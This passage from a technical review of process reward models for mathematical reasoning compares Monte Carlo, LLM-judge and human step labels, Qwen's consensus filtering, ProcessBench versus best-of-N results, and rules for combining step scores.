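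Xie and colleagues measured how often labels are wrong by comparing them with the human labels in PRM800K's test data. Hard Monte Carlo labels from seven Qwen completers matched the human labels on only 61.0% to 66.5% of steps, whereas Math-Shepherd's team had measured 86% agreement on grade-school problems. A larger completer did not help. A general model with 14 billion parameters matched on 61.0% of steps, and a mathematics model with 1.5 billion matched on 65.5%. About 73% of all labelled steps in PRM800K are correct. If the test steps have a similar mix, approving every step would have matched the human labels more often than any of the seven completers did.

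To remove the false positives, the same researchers then used a small language model to find continuations that reached the right answer only by correcting the step in question, and counted them as failures. A PRM trained on the same solutions with the new labels scored 44.3 on ProcessBench, up from 30.4. This is good evidence that repaired mistakes make Monte Carlo labels less reliable.

### Consensus filtering

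Qwen's remedy was to keep a solution only if the Monte Carlo labels and the LLM judge agreed on it. The procedure has four steps:

1. Label each step with eight continuations. The first step from which all eight fail is the Monte Carlo estimate of the first error. If there is no such step, the estimate is that the solution has no error.
2. Have Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct check the solution and locate the first error, if any.
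3. Keep the solution if both methods name the same step or both find no error. Otherwise, discard the whole solution.
4. Train on the remaining solutions, using the steps up to and including the first error.

With a competent judge, the filter would discard both attempts at the baker's problem. In the attempt with the wrong subtraction, the Monte Carlo labels place the first error at step 3, but the judge would place it at step 2. In the attempt with 1.6 trays, the labels place an error at step 1, but the judge would find no errors.

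The filter kept about 40% of the 860,000 solutions. A PRM trained on that 40% clearly beat the one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels and roughly matched the one trained on all the judge's labels. When the team applied the filter to 3 million solutions, it kept half.

Agreement is informative because the two methods make different mistakes. The Monte Carlo method uses the answer key but doesn't examine the step, while the judge examines the step without the answer key. As an invented example, suppose each method locates the first error correctly in 60% of solutions, their mistakes are independent, and wrong labels are spread evenly over five other positions. Both are right in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of solutions, and they agree on a wrong position in 0.4 × 0.4 ÷ 5 = 3.2%. The filter would then keep about 39% of the solutions, close to Qwen's 40%, and 92% of those kept would have the right label.

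Real mistakes are not fully independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that LLM judges share errors, so the number of judges that agree overstates the independent evidence. Combining a judge with a sampling method probably reduces this overlap, but Qwen used its own models for both, and both are likely to make errors on the same difficult problems.

Filtering shrinks the training set but doesn't reduce the labelling work, because every solution needs both kinds of label before filtering. Duan and colleagues estimate that Qwen's labelling took more than 2³⁴ (about 17 billion) generated tokens. They based the estimate on statistics from their own data because Qwen did not release its training set. For the same reason, nobody outside Qwen can rerun the filter on the original solutions.

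The filter also works poorly on solutions that reach the right answer despite a flawed step. Monte Carlo estimation will usually mark such a solution as correct, since the solution reached the right answer after the flaw and other continuations probably will too. The filter then discards the solution if the judge finds the flaw, because the two methods disagree, and keeps it as a correct example if the judge misses it. The PRM therefore trains on few examples that would teach it to reject these solutions.

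Other groups have used similar checks. *Athena* (2025), which trains PRMs for problems with images, keeps only the steps that a weak and a strong completer label the same way. This removes some labels that depend on the completer's skill, but both completers could still repair the same mistake. In operations research, *OR-PRM* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) generated solutions by Monte Carlo tree search and had GPT-4o check each step.

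*Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) gives separate evidence that careful filtering can matter more than the amount of data. Its PRM writes a critique before giving a verdict. Training on 65,000 critiques that matched known step labels produced a much better PRM than training on 128,000 critiques that matched only the correct verdict on the whole solution.

### Hard labels, soft labels and the cut-off

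Hard and soft labels gave similar results before filtering, but hard labels did substantially better on both ProcessBench and best-of-8 after filtering. Zhang and colleagues think noise in the unfiltered data had hidden the difference.

If two of eight continuations from a correct but difficult step succeed, the step's hard label is 1 and its soft label is 0.25. Once the judge has also approved the step, there is good reason to believe it is correct, but a PRM trained on the soft label still learns to give it a low score. Soft labels are also imprecise with only eight continuations. If the true chance of success is 50%, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 8), or about 0.18.

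In its first attempt, the team used cross-entropy loss for hard labels and mean squared error for soft ones. If it did the same after filtering, the loss function rather than the labels could account for some of the gap.

The team also tested how many continuations must succeed for a step to count as correct. On the 3 million unfiltered solutions, results on both tests got worse as that number rose, so the best rule was to count a step as correct if any continuation succeeded.

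A stricter rule labels more correct steps as wrong in hard problems. If each continuation from a correct step has a 30% chance of success, at least one of eight will succeed 94% of the time, but at least four will succeed only 19% of the time. The lenient rule accepts more wrong steps, but the judge can catch some of those during filtering.

Fractional labels can work better when they measure something other than the chance of finishing the problem. *AURORA* (Tan, Yao and colleagues, 2025) had a judge assess each step under several prompts and averaged the verdicts, so a label of 0.75 reflects uncertainty about whether the step is correct. Qwen's result is therefore a reason to avoid soft Monte Carlo labels on filtered data, but not soft labels in general.

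### The released models

In January 2025, Qwen released PRMs with 7 and 72 billion parameters, trained on filtered data with hard labels. These are their ProcessBench scores, with those of the PRM800K model, the judge and OpenAI's o1-mini for comparison:

| Model | Average | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 56.5 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |
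| **Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B** | 73.5 | 82.4 | 77.6 | 67.5 | 66.3 |
| **Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B** | 78.3 | 87.3 | 80.6 | 74.3 | 71.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct (the judge) | 61.2 | 76.2 | 61.8 | 54.6 | 52.2 |
| o1-mini | **87.9** | **93.2** | **88.9** | **87.2** | **82.4** |

Both models performed much better than earlier open-weight PRMs. The 7B model found the first error in 55.7% of the faulty OlympiadBench solutions, compared with 35.7% for the PRM800K model, and accepted almost as many of the correct ones (85.5% against 87.3%). The 72B model has ten times the parameters but scored only 4.8 points higher on average than the 7B model.

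The team also tested its 72-billion-parameter ORM, which scored each partial solution separately. It averaged 38.9, more than the Math-Shepherd and RLHFlow PRMs. An ORM never learns from step labels, so those PRMs' labels had given them little advantage at finding errors, though the ORM was about ten times larger and had a stronger base model.

Zhang and colleagues' experiments leave much of the released models' improvement unexplained. The PRM trained on the filtered part of the 860,000 solutions did about as well as the judge-labelled one, which scored 46.5, while the released 7B model scored 73.5. The released model's training set had more than four times as many filtered solutions, written by a wider range of models, and the experiments don't separate the effects of quantity and variety. They also don't include a PRM trained on the judge's labels for all 3 million solutions, so they don't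 show whether the final model needed the Monte Carlo labels.

### Why the 7B model beats its judge

The released 7B model scored 12.3 points higher than the 72B model that checked its training data, even though the larger model's score came from a majority vote over eight critiques.

Filtering probably accounts for some of this. The PRM learned only from the judge's labels that the Monte Carlo method supported, and that method used the answer key, so these labels were probably more accurate than the judge's labels overall. Training on all of the judge's labels was not enough, at least with 860,000 solutions. The PRM trained that way scored 46.5, well below the judge.

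F1 makes the PRM's lead over the judge look larger than a plain average of the two accuracies would. The judge reported errors cautiously, and its low accuracy on solutions with errors pulls the harmonic mean down sharply. On OlympiadBench, it found 38.7% of errors and accepted 92.6% of correct solutions, compared with 55.7% and 85.5% for the PRM. With a plain average, the PRM's lead across the four ProcessBench subsets would be 6.0 points instead of 12.3. The PRM still comes out ahead, so it did learn to find errors that the judge missed.

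### The same team built the benchmark

The paper on these PRMs has nine authors, eight of whom also worked on ProcessBench. This overlap doesn't make the scores untrustworthy, because human experts labelled the test cases and anyone can repeat the test with the public cases and model weights.

Because ProcessBench and Qwen's PRMs share an origin, the test is closer to the PRMs' training data. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct split ProcessBench's solutions into steps and also judged that training data. According to Zheng and colleagues' breakdown, two Qwen2.5-Math models wrote 768 of the 3,400 test solutions (23%). The same two models wrote some of the training solutions. The Qwen team also used ProcessBench scores to compare label types and cut-offs, so the PRMs' final scores may be slightly too high.

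Zhang and colleagues also describe removing test problems from PRM800K but not from their own 500,000 problems. Still, familiarity alone can't explain the result, because the PRMs from the failed first attempt learned from solutions by the same Qwen models and scored only 40.2.

Qwen's 7B model beat Skywork's 7B PRM by 31 points on ProcessBench but by only 0.4 points on PRMBench, which a different group built. PRMBench's treatment of redundant steps explains part of the smaller lead, but even on its soundness categories the lead was only 2.5 points. Qwen's labels and filter clearly made its models better at locating a first error, but the improvement may be much smaller on other tests of step correctness.

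### Using only one kind of label

Ding and colleagues challenge the idea that Monte Carlo labels need a strong judge. They describe Qwen's approach as essentially distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one how to find errors. In their own method, they use only Monte Carlo labels and try to correct them for the completer's ability.

They first choose problems that the completer solves fairly often. If a solution to one of these has the right final answer, they treat every step as correct. They run Monte Carlo labelling only on solutions with wrong answers. For the last few steps before the estimated first error, they replace the hard label with

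$$y_t = \min\left(\frac{c_t}{SC(q)},\ 1\right)$$

where *c*ₜ is the soft label and *SC*(*q*) is the share of the completer's own attempts at the problem that succeed. If the completer normally succeeds half the time, a soft label of 0.25 becomes 0.5, and anything from 0.5 upwards becomes 1. Earlier steps keep their hard labels. A mixture of this kind worked better than hard labels alone or soft labels throughout, whereas Qwen had seen little difference between hard and soft labels before filtering.

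This method produced a 7B PRM that averaged 56.8 on ProcessBench, using 101,000 solutions and a completer of only 1.5 billion parameters. With 197,000 solutions and three completers, the average rose to 59.1, slightly above the PRM800K model's 56.5. The whole approach may therefore be better than the results from plain Monte Carlo labels suggested.

The PRMs trained on the improved labels were still too strict on hard problems. The better of the two accepted only 47.8% of correct OlympiadBench solutions, and its F1 there was 45.9, compared with 50.7 for the PRM800K model. Its higher average came mainly from GSM8K. Ding and colleagues had also studied label errors on ProcessBench and compared settings by their scores on it, which may have improved their results.

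Duan and colleagues used a judge without Monte Carlo labels. Their judge was the reasoning model QwQ-32B, and they trained the same 7B base model as Qwen. With labels on 100,000 solutions, their model scored about 67 on ProcessBench. Qwen had reached only 46.5 with 860,000 solutions labelled by its weaker judge alone. After Duan and colleagues selected more solutions from a pool of over a million, their score rose to 75.0, which is 1.5 points above Qwen's 7B model, at an estimated 6% of Qwen's labelling cost. The problems and solutions also differed, so the judge alone doesn't explain the gap. But the result suggests that Qwen needed the Monte Carlo check partly because its judge was weak, and that a developer with a strong reasoning model can skip the check.

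## Why best-of-N misjudges these models

Zhang and colleagues also used the four PRMs from their label comparison to choose answers, and the ranking of the PRMs changed. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct generated eight solutions to each problem in seven benchmarks, and each PRM selected the solution with the highest product of step scores.

| Labels | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo (Math-Shepherd) | 28.9 | 64.3 |
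| Monte Carlo (Qwen) | 40.1 | **65.9** |
| LLM judge | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| Human (PRM800K) | **56.5** | 64.9 |
| Majority voting, no PRM | – | 66.2 |

The PRM trained on Qwen's Monte Carlo labels was best at selecting answers, followed by the one trained on the judge's labels and then the one trained on human labels. Their order on ProcessBench was the reverse. The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's data was worst at selecting answers, although Zhang and colleagues write that human labels did worst. None of the four PRMs beat majority voting.

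Qwen's model trained on Monte Carlo labels beat the one trained on human labels (PRM800K) by only 1.0 point on average, mostly because of Minerva Math, where it scored 41.9 against 37.1. Its average lead on the other six benchmarks was 0.4 points. Scoring the PRM800K model by its lowest step score instead of the product of its step scores raises its average from 64.9 to 65.6. In Qwen's first attempt, two PRMs with the same ProcessBench score of 40.2 differed by 1.1 points in best-of-8. These differences are too small to show that human labels make a PRM worse at choosing answers, but they do show that best-of-8 can miss a 16-point difference in error-finding.

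### How a PRM gains from missing an error

Zhang and colleagues attribute the disagreement to solutions that reach the right answer through a flawed step. They hand-checked a random sample of solutions with correct answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and found that, as in ProcessBench, the share with a flawed step rose with problem difficulty. Best-of-N counts these flawed solutions as successes, so a PRM can score higher by missing the flaw than by detecting it.

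Suppose the policy model makes two attempts at the baker's problem. The first writes 60 − 24 = 46, then divides 36 by 2 and answers 18. The second correctly finds 36 rolls but writes 36 ÷ 2 = 17. A PRM that catches both mistakes scores both attempts low and has little basis for choosing between them, while one that catches only the bad division picks the first attempt and gets full credit for its correct answer.

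This argument applies only to problems where every sampled solution with the right answer used flawed reasoning, which should happen mostly on Olympiad problems. A perfect PRM would still get credit whenever the sample contained a fully sound solution, because such a solution also ends in the right answer.

Zhang and colleagues measured how often each PRM identified the wrong step in the 521 ProcessBench solutions that have a right answer but contain a wrong step. Their averages give the four subsets equal weight, although GSM8K supplies only seven of the cases. The last column below counts every case once, using totals calculated from the published percentages.

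| PRM | Average of four subsets | All 521 cases |
|---|---|---|
| RLHFlow 8B, DeepSeek data | 9.7% | 11.7% |
| Math-Shepherd 7B | 13.9% | 14.0% |
| EurusPRM, Stage 2 | 27.4% | 21.5% |
| Skywork 7B | 27.8% | 16.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 38.2% | 33.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 53.9% | 55.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | **58.1%** | **65.6%** |

A PRM can have a low rate because it accepted flawed solutions or because it rejected them for the wrong step. Skywork's 7B model rejected about two-thirds of the correct OlympiadBench solutions, so it probably also rejected many flawed ones, but for the wrong step.

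A comparison within the MATH subset gives better evidence that some PRMs are more likely to miss an error when the final answer is right. Skywork's 7B model found the first error in 43.8% of all faulty MATH solutions, but in only 26.6% of those with a right answer. The rate fell from 36.4% to 27.7% for EurusPRM Stage 2, and from 18.0% to 12.8% for Math-Shepherd. It did not fall for the PRM800K model (48.0% and 50.0%) or Qwen's released 7B model (68.0% and 68.1%). The models did not split this way on the Olympiad subsets. On OlympiadBench every PRM did somewhat worse when the answer was right, and on Omni-MATH most showed little difference.

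### From judging steps to judging answers

Zhang and colleagues also looked at where each PRM gives its lowest score, which largely decides a solution's rank under the product rule and entirely decides it under the minimum rule. For Math-Shepherd, Skywork's 7B model and both EurusPRM models, the lowest score fell on the final step in more than 40% of solutions. In a seven-step solution, a randomly placed lowest score would fall there about 14% of the time. The final step usually contains the answer, so these PRMs often ranked solutions by the answer rather than the reasoning before it. The proportion was much lower for Qwen's released models.

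Zhang and colleagues conclude that optimising for best-of-N has turned such PRMs into something close to ORMs. The pattern is clear, but the training labels could also produce it without any tuning for best-of-N. In Monte Carlo labelling, the label on the final step records only whether the answer is right, and EurusPRM derives its step scores from outcome labels. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to train the same PRM on the same labels and vary only the test used to choose its settings.

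In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, a PRM beat an actual ORM even when it was used like one, with solutions ranked only by its last score. The paper suggests that training on every step may help a model form better internal representations, even if nobody uses the step scores afterwards.

### Which aggregation rule suits which labels

The best way to combine step scores depends on what the scores mean. If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier ones are, the product is the probability that the whole solution is correct:

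$$P(\text{all steps correct}) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(\text{step } t \text{ correct} \mid \text{steps } 1 \text{ to } t-1 \text{ correct})$$

The minimum is also reasonable, because one wrong step is enough to spoil a solution.

A value model's scores don't combine this way. Each one already takes account of everything written so far, so multiplying them counts the same doubts repeatedly. The last score uses the most information. Here are invented value scores for two solutions:

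| Solution | Value after each step | Product | Minimum | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: hard start, then a breakthrough | 0.3, 0.3, 0.5, 0.9, 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.3 | **0.98** |
| B: easy start, then trouble | 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 | **0.19** | **0.5** | 0.5 |

Solution A almost certainly ends with the right answer, but the product and the minimum both rank B higher because A's early scores were low.

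In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) builds a reward model on this idea at Meta. Its score at each token should equal the expected final reward given the text so far. Training adds two penalties to the usual loss, one for intermediate scores that differ from the final score and one for jumps in score between neighbouring tokens. In one test, a response listed the first ten Fibonacci numbers but gave 10 instead of 8. The score dropped sharply at the mistake, then partly recovered as the later numbers were correct. Rating the response by its minimum score would keep the full drop, while using the last score would reflect the recovery. A version trained on mathematics with outcome labels alone averaged 44.9 on ProcessBench, compared with 78.3 for Qwen's much larger 72B PRM.

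Zhang and colleagues report that the last score worked best for their PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels, and the product or minimum for those trained on judge or human labels. Their results for released models fit this less well. These are best-of-8 averages with the 7B policy model:

| PRM | Last | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's 7B, trained on Math-Shepherd data | **65.4** | 64.3 | 64.9 |
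| Math-Shepherd 7B | 64.1 | 64.2 | **64.5** |
| RLHFlow 8B, DeepSeek data | 63.1 | **64.9** | 63.5 |
| Skywork 7B | **65.6** | 64.8 | 64.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 64.7 | 64.9 | **65.6** |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 66.1 | **67.6** | 67.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 68.5 | **69.3** | 69.2 |

The first three PRMs were trained on Monte Carlo labels, but ranking solutions by the last step's score worked best for only one of them. That advantage disappeared when a 72B policy model wrote the solutions, with the three scoring rules reaching 69.3, 69.5 and 69.4.

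*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) found that ranking solutions by the score of their last step worked poorly with a PRM trained on PRM800K and much better with one trained on Math-Shepherd's labels. For a strong PRM, how the step scores are combined may hardly matter. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) tested Qwen's released 7B PRM on 23 problem sets, with eight solutions per problem. The last score reached 72.7%, the minimum 72.2%, the average 72.1% and the product 72.0%, with no significant difference between them. The highest step score did significantly worse, at 68.8%, since one good step is weak evidence that the others are correct.

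*The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) likewise found that using the average score worked slightly better than using the minimum, and that using the highest score worked poorly. But in *ToolComp* (2025), a benchmark where models solve tasks by calling several software tools, using the highest score was by far the best rule, so a developer who applies a PRM outside mathematics should test the aggregation rule again.

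### An audit of the product rule

The product rule is biased towards short solutions. An independent researcher, Pengfei Zheng (2026), in *StrictPRMBench*, tested how much this matters when a solution loses a step. The audit compares the product with the geometric mean, which adjusts for the number of steps *T*:

$$\text{GM} = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right)^{1/T}$$

A solution whose steps score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9 has a product of 0.454 and a geometric mean of 0.821. Deleting the third step, with the other scores unchanged, raises the product by 43% to 0.648 and the geometric mean by 5% to 0.865. Deleting any step that scores below 1 raises the product, even if the argument needs that step. The geometric mean rises only if the deleted step scored below the mean.

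Zheng used fixed pools of 32 solutions per problem, written by QwQ-32B-Preview for GSM8K and MATH problems. In each pool, Zheng replaced one solution with a copy of another that had a step removed. The edited copies had to be scored again because the missing step might lead a PRM to score the remaining steps lower. Zheng then counted how often the selected solution changed.

The product rule changed its choice more often in all 14 comparisons, which covered seven reward models on two benchmarks. The average gap was 9.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.5 to 10.9), and 11 of the 14 gaps were significant after correction for multiple tests. The largest gap, 26.7 points, came from a small general-purpose reward model that Zheng had adapted to score steps.

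Qwen's 7B PRM was much more stable. Its selected solution changed in 4.0% of GSM8K cases under the product and 3.2% under the geometric mean. On MATH the rates were 8.2% and 6.9%. Neither difference was significant. In the unedited pools, both rules led to the right answer on 447 of 500 GSM8K problems. On 500 MATH problems, the product led to 372 right answers and the geometric mean to 369, even though the two rules led to different solutions on 216 of them.

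Zheng cautions that a changed choice is not necessarily worse, and a separate human review of unedited pools found no majority preference in 374 of 420 comparisons. Zheng withdrew an earlier claim that three experts had replicated the results, because the three completed workbooks were identical files. The step scores for the main edited solutions are missing, so outsiders can't fully test a new rule on the same cases. The audit is a reason to check the product rule when using older PRMs, but it doesn't justify abandoning the rule with Qwen's.

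### How well the PRMs choose answers

Best-of-N does measure something useful: how many more problems a user would solve by adding the PRM. These are Qwen's results, with the product rule for every PRM:

| Method | 7B policy, N = 8 | 7B policy, N = 64 | 72B policy, N = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 66.2 | 56.3 | 70.2 |
| Math-Shepherd 7B | 64.2 | 51.4 | 68.1 |
| RLHFlow 8B, DeepSeek data | 64.9 | 53.1 | 69.3 |
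| Skywork 7B | 64.8 | 53.7 | 69.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 64.9 | 55.2 | 69.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 67.6 | 56.1 | 69.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | **69.3** | 59.2 | 70.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B (ORM) | 68.9 | **60.5** | **70.8** |
| pass@N (upper limit) | 74.7 | 76.3 | 77.5 |

The N = 64 column uses a different set of six benchmarks, so its averages aren't comparable with the others.

All the earlier open PRMs did worse than majority voting, which needs no further model runs once the solutions exist. With eight solutions from the 7B policy model, Qwen's 7B PRM beat majority voting by 1.4 points and its 72B PRM by 3.1. A perfect selector would have gained 8.5 points, so even the larger PRM captured only about a third of the possible improvement.

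The 72B PRM had no clear advantage over Qwen's ORM of the same size. It led by 0.4 points in the first test and trailed by 0.1 with the 72B policy model. At N = 64 the ORM led by 1.3 points, but only because of AIME 2024, where it solved 11 of 30 problems to the PRM's 7. The PRM led by an average of 1.1 points on the other five benchmarks. These results give little reason to collect step labels for choosing among finished solutions if a good ORM is available.

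With the 72B policy model, Qwen's 7B PRM scored just below majority voting. Subject matter explains this better than Zhang and colleagues' interpretation that a 7B PRM struggles to supervise a model ten times larger. The PRM scored 8.5 points below the vote on MMLU STEM, whose multiple-choice questions cover science as well as mathematics, but 1.0 point above it on average across the other six benchmarks. On three Chinese mathematics benchmarks, it also beat the vote on the 72B model's solutions, by 84.4 to 83.2.

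Zhang and colleagues had QwQ-32B-Preview, a general reasoning model without step-level training, choose among the 7B policy model's solutions by comparing them two at a time in a knockout tournament. It averaged 67.6, the same as the 7B PRM, but had to write out seven judgements per problem.

Later tests by other groups broadly confirm that Qwen's PRMs help modestly. On Cinquin and colleagues' 23 problem sets, majority voting scored 71.4%, and the PRM scored 0.6 to 1.3 points higher under its four good aggregation rules. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) used six policy models' solutions to MATH problems, with N from 8 to 128. Qwen's PRM averaged 74.1%, and a new method that used less step supervision did only slightly better.

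The scores remain informative on harder problems. *TRIM* (2026) had a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model attempt AIME problems and checked whether the 7B PRM's scores separated right solutions from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.84, meaning a randomly chosen right solution would outscore a randomly chosen wrong one 84% of the time. If the calculation pooled solutions across problems, this figure overstates the benefit for best-of-N, because some of the separation would come from telling easy problems from hard ones. The 7B PRM was less successful in finance, where *Fin-PRM* (2025) found that its gains shrank as the number of samples grew and that it eventually did worse than majority voting.

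### Search guided by step scores

A PRM can also guide a solution while the policy model is writing it, which an ordinary ORM isn't trained to do. In greedy search, the policy model proposes several versions of the next step, the PRM scores them, and the highest-scoring one becomes part of the solution. Zhang and colleagues tried this with eight candidates per step and the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the policy model:

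| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 57.4 |
| Majority voting over 8 solutions | 62.5 |
| Greedy search, Skywork 7B | 62.2 |
| Greedy search, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 63.5 |
| Greedy search, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | **66.6** |
| Best-of-8 with Qwen's 72B ORM | 66.5 |

Guiding generation step by step with the 72B PRM did no better than using the ORM to choose from eight finished solutions. Zhang and colleagues point out that the two methods generate about the same amount of text, and that greedy search can't return to an earlier step.

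Cinquin and colleagues tested searches that can keep or revisit several partial solutions, using Qwen's 7B policy model and 7B PRM. Beam search, which carries the four best partial solutions forward, reached at most 71.9% accuracy, and Monte Carlo tree search reached 71.2%. Neither beat best-of-8, at 72.7%, although both generated considerably more text. Giving greedy search 20 candidates per step instead of 6 didn't help, as accuracy went from 71.6% to 71.2%.

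They trace the failure to unreliable scores early in a solution. The correlation between a step's score and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end, but about 0.37 ten steps earlier. Some of that decline would appear even if the PRM judged every step correctly, because a policy model can make a mistake after a good start. The search results are stronger evidence that this PRM guides search poorly, though they cover only one pairing of policy model and PRM.

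In *GPRM*, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), a different group that includes Alibaba researchers, present a newer design in which the PRM judges each step using the later steps and its own earlier verdicts. They report a gain of 5.6 points in greedy search with eight candidates. But the policy model must complete a solution from every candidate step before GPRM can score that step, which uses up much of the computation that step-by-step guidance is supposed to save.

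### When the right answer is enough

A user who only wants correct final answers has no reason to mind a PRM that tolerates flawed steps. Best-of-N tests that user's actual task, and a higher ProcessBench score is valuable only if it leads to more correct answers. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) make this case in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* and recommend testing reward models the way people will use them.

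In their own experiments, Liu and colleagues compared six open PRMs on MATH problems, using two policy models and three tasks: best-of-N, beam search and Monte Carlo tree search. PRMs with higher ProcessBench scores tended to do better, but there were large exceptions. Skywork's 7B model had only a moderate ProcessBench score, yet ranked first in four of the six combinations of policy model and task. They also put the rank correlation between ProcessBench and best-of-N in Qwen's results at about 0.52, where 1 would mean identical rankings. PRMBench's small comparison had found almost no relationship, with a Somers' D of −0.05.

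Two other comparisons show that whether best-of-N and ProcessBench rank PRMs the same way depends on which PRMs a study includes. Ding and colleagues rescored one shared set of solutions with several PRMs. Their own Monte Carlo model and Qwen's released 7B model tied at 70.1% in best-of-8, although their ProcessBench scores were 59.1 and 73.5. In tests by Xie and colleagues, both measures ranked Qwen's 7B model first, their own model with corrected labels second and their plain Monte Carlo model third. In best-of-8, these three scored 65.6%, 63.2% and 60.4% with a 3-billion-parameter policy model, and 73.1%, 71.2% and 70.1% with a 7-billion-parameter one.

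Best-of-N can therefore show that a PRM is weak, but it is a poor way to tell whether a good one scores the reasoning or mostly the final answer. The difference matters to a student who will study the steps, or to a mathematician whose proof has no final answer to check.

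## Other sources of step labels and step scores

Most of the PRMs compared so far learned from human labels, sampled continuations or an LLM judge. EurusPRM is an exception, and other groups have since found more ways to avoid or reduce step-by-step labelling. They derive step scores from final answers, use a language model's own probabilities, generate problems that a program can check exactly, or choose more carefully which solutions to label.

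### Step scores from an outcome model

*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* obtains step scores from a model trained only as an ORM. The ORM has no scoring head. It uses two copies of one language model, a fixed reference π_ref and a copy π_θ that training adjusts, and its reward for a solution *y* is a scaled log-ratio:

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Training raises this reward for solutions with correct answers and lowers it for the rest. One version uses the standard cross-entropy loss, with σ(r(*y*)) as the predicted probability that the answer is correct.

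A language model's probability for a text is the product of its token probabilities, so the log-ratio splits into a sum over tokens. The reward for step *t* is the part of the sum that falls within that step:

$$r_t = \beta \sum_{i \in \text{step } t} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid y_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid y_{<i})}$$

Suppose the reference model gives the baker's wrong subtraction a probability of 0.02 and the trained copy gives it 0.002. With β = 0.05, the paper's setting, the step's reward is 0.05 × log(0.002/0.02), or about −0.12.

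The paper justifies this split with an identity for the running total *q*ₜ, the sum of the step rewards up to step *t*:

$$q_t = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid y_{\le t})}\left[e^{r(y)/\beta}\right]$$

The right-hand side is a kind of average reward over all the ways the reference model might finish the solution. The two sides match because e^(r(*y*)/β) equals the ratio π_θ(*y*)/π_ref(*y*). Averaging this ratio over the reference model's continuations cancels their π_ref probabilities, and their π_θ probabilities sum to 1. This leaves only the ratio for the text up to step *t*, whose scaled logarithm is *q*ₜ.

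The running total therefore estimates much the same thing as a Monte Carlo label, without any sampling. A very large β turns the average into the ordinary mean, like a soft label, and a very small β turns it into the maximum, like a hard label. The paper argues that *q*ₜ should be more accurate than either because soft labels tend to be too low and hard labels too high. But a value between the two can be far from the true one, and β = 0.05 can put *q*ₜ very close to the hard label. If a quarter of the continuations had a reward of 1 and the rest 0, *q*ₜ would be 0.93, while the mean would be 0.25.

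The derivation assumes only that the reward is a log-ratio of two language models, so the identity holds even if the model has learned the wrong rewards. With perfect rewards, *q*ₜ would still measure how promising the solution is, rather than whether the step is correct.

The paper's abstract claims better results than a Math-Shepherd-style PRM with less than 1/38 of the training data. The introduction instead compares computation, stating that collecting step labels from sampled continuations takes 38.8 times as many arithmetic operations as training an ORM. The training set had 33,000 problems with eight solutions each, and adding Math-Shepherd's step labels did not improve results further. Scoring takes twice as much computation as with an ordinary PRM because both models have to run, although the reference model made little difference when the base model had already gone through preference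 training.

That claim is based on best-of-N tests. On ProcessBench, the two EurusPRM models built with this method averaged only 31.2 and 31.3, close to Math-Shepherd's 31.5 and about 25 points below the PRM800K model. The Stage 2 model scored 47.3 on GSM8K but only 20.9 on Omni-MATH. The method produces Monte Carlo-style scores with much less compute, but these results don't suggest that the scores are better at locating errors.

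### Final answers as labels for every step

*FreePRM* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses final answers more directly, labeling every step correct if the solution's answer is right and every step wrong if it isn't. In the baker's failed attempt, even the step 4 × 15 = 60 gets a label of 0.

To limit the damage, the PRM predicts three probabilities for each step: right, wrong and a neutral "buffer". The loss is

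$$L_t = \begin{cases} -\log(p_{\text{right}} + b\,p_{\text{buffer}}) & \text{if the label is 1} \\ -\log(p_{\text{wrong}} + b\,p_{\text{buffer}}) & \text{if the label is 0} \end{cases}$$

where *b* is 0 or 1. Suppose the model gives 4 × 15 = 60 probabilities of 0.6 for right, 0.1 for wrong and 0.3 for buffer. The false label of 0 costs −log 0.1 = 2.3 without the buffer but only −log 0.4 = 0.9 with it, so the label changes the model less. A model could minimise this loss by calling every step neutral. To prevent that, *b* is random and equals 1 with probability *p*_buffer. The last step has no buffer and counts extra in the loss, because its label is the most trustworthy.

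FreePRM, which Sun and colleagues trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on Math-Shepherd's solutions without the step labels, averaged 53.0 on ProcessBench. Qwen's team had reached only 28.9 with the same base model and the original labels, so the step labels seem to have added very little. In tests on a fifth of the data, even the plain version, with no buffer or extra weight, scored 28.5. The buffer raised that to 34.3, and tripling the weight of the last step raised it to 49.1.

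When Sun and colleagues trained the model on 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the data, it scored 49.1, 41.7, 44.3, 46.4 and 53.0, and the share of correct OlympiadBench solutions it accepted varied between 40% and 89%. Swings this large suggest that a repeat run could give a score noticeably different from 53.0. FreePRM also still needs an answer key.

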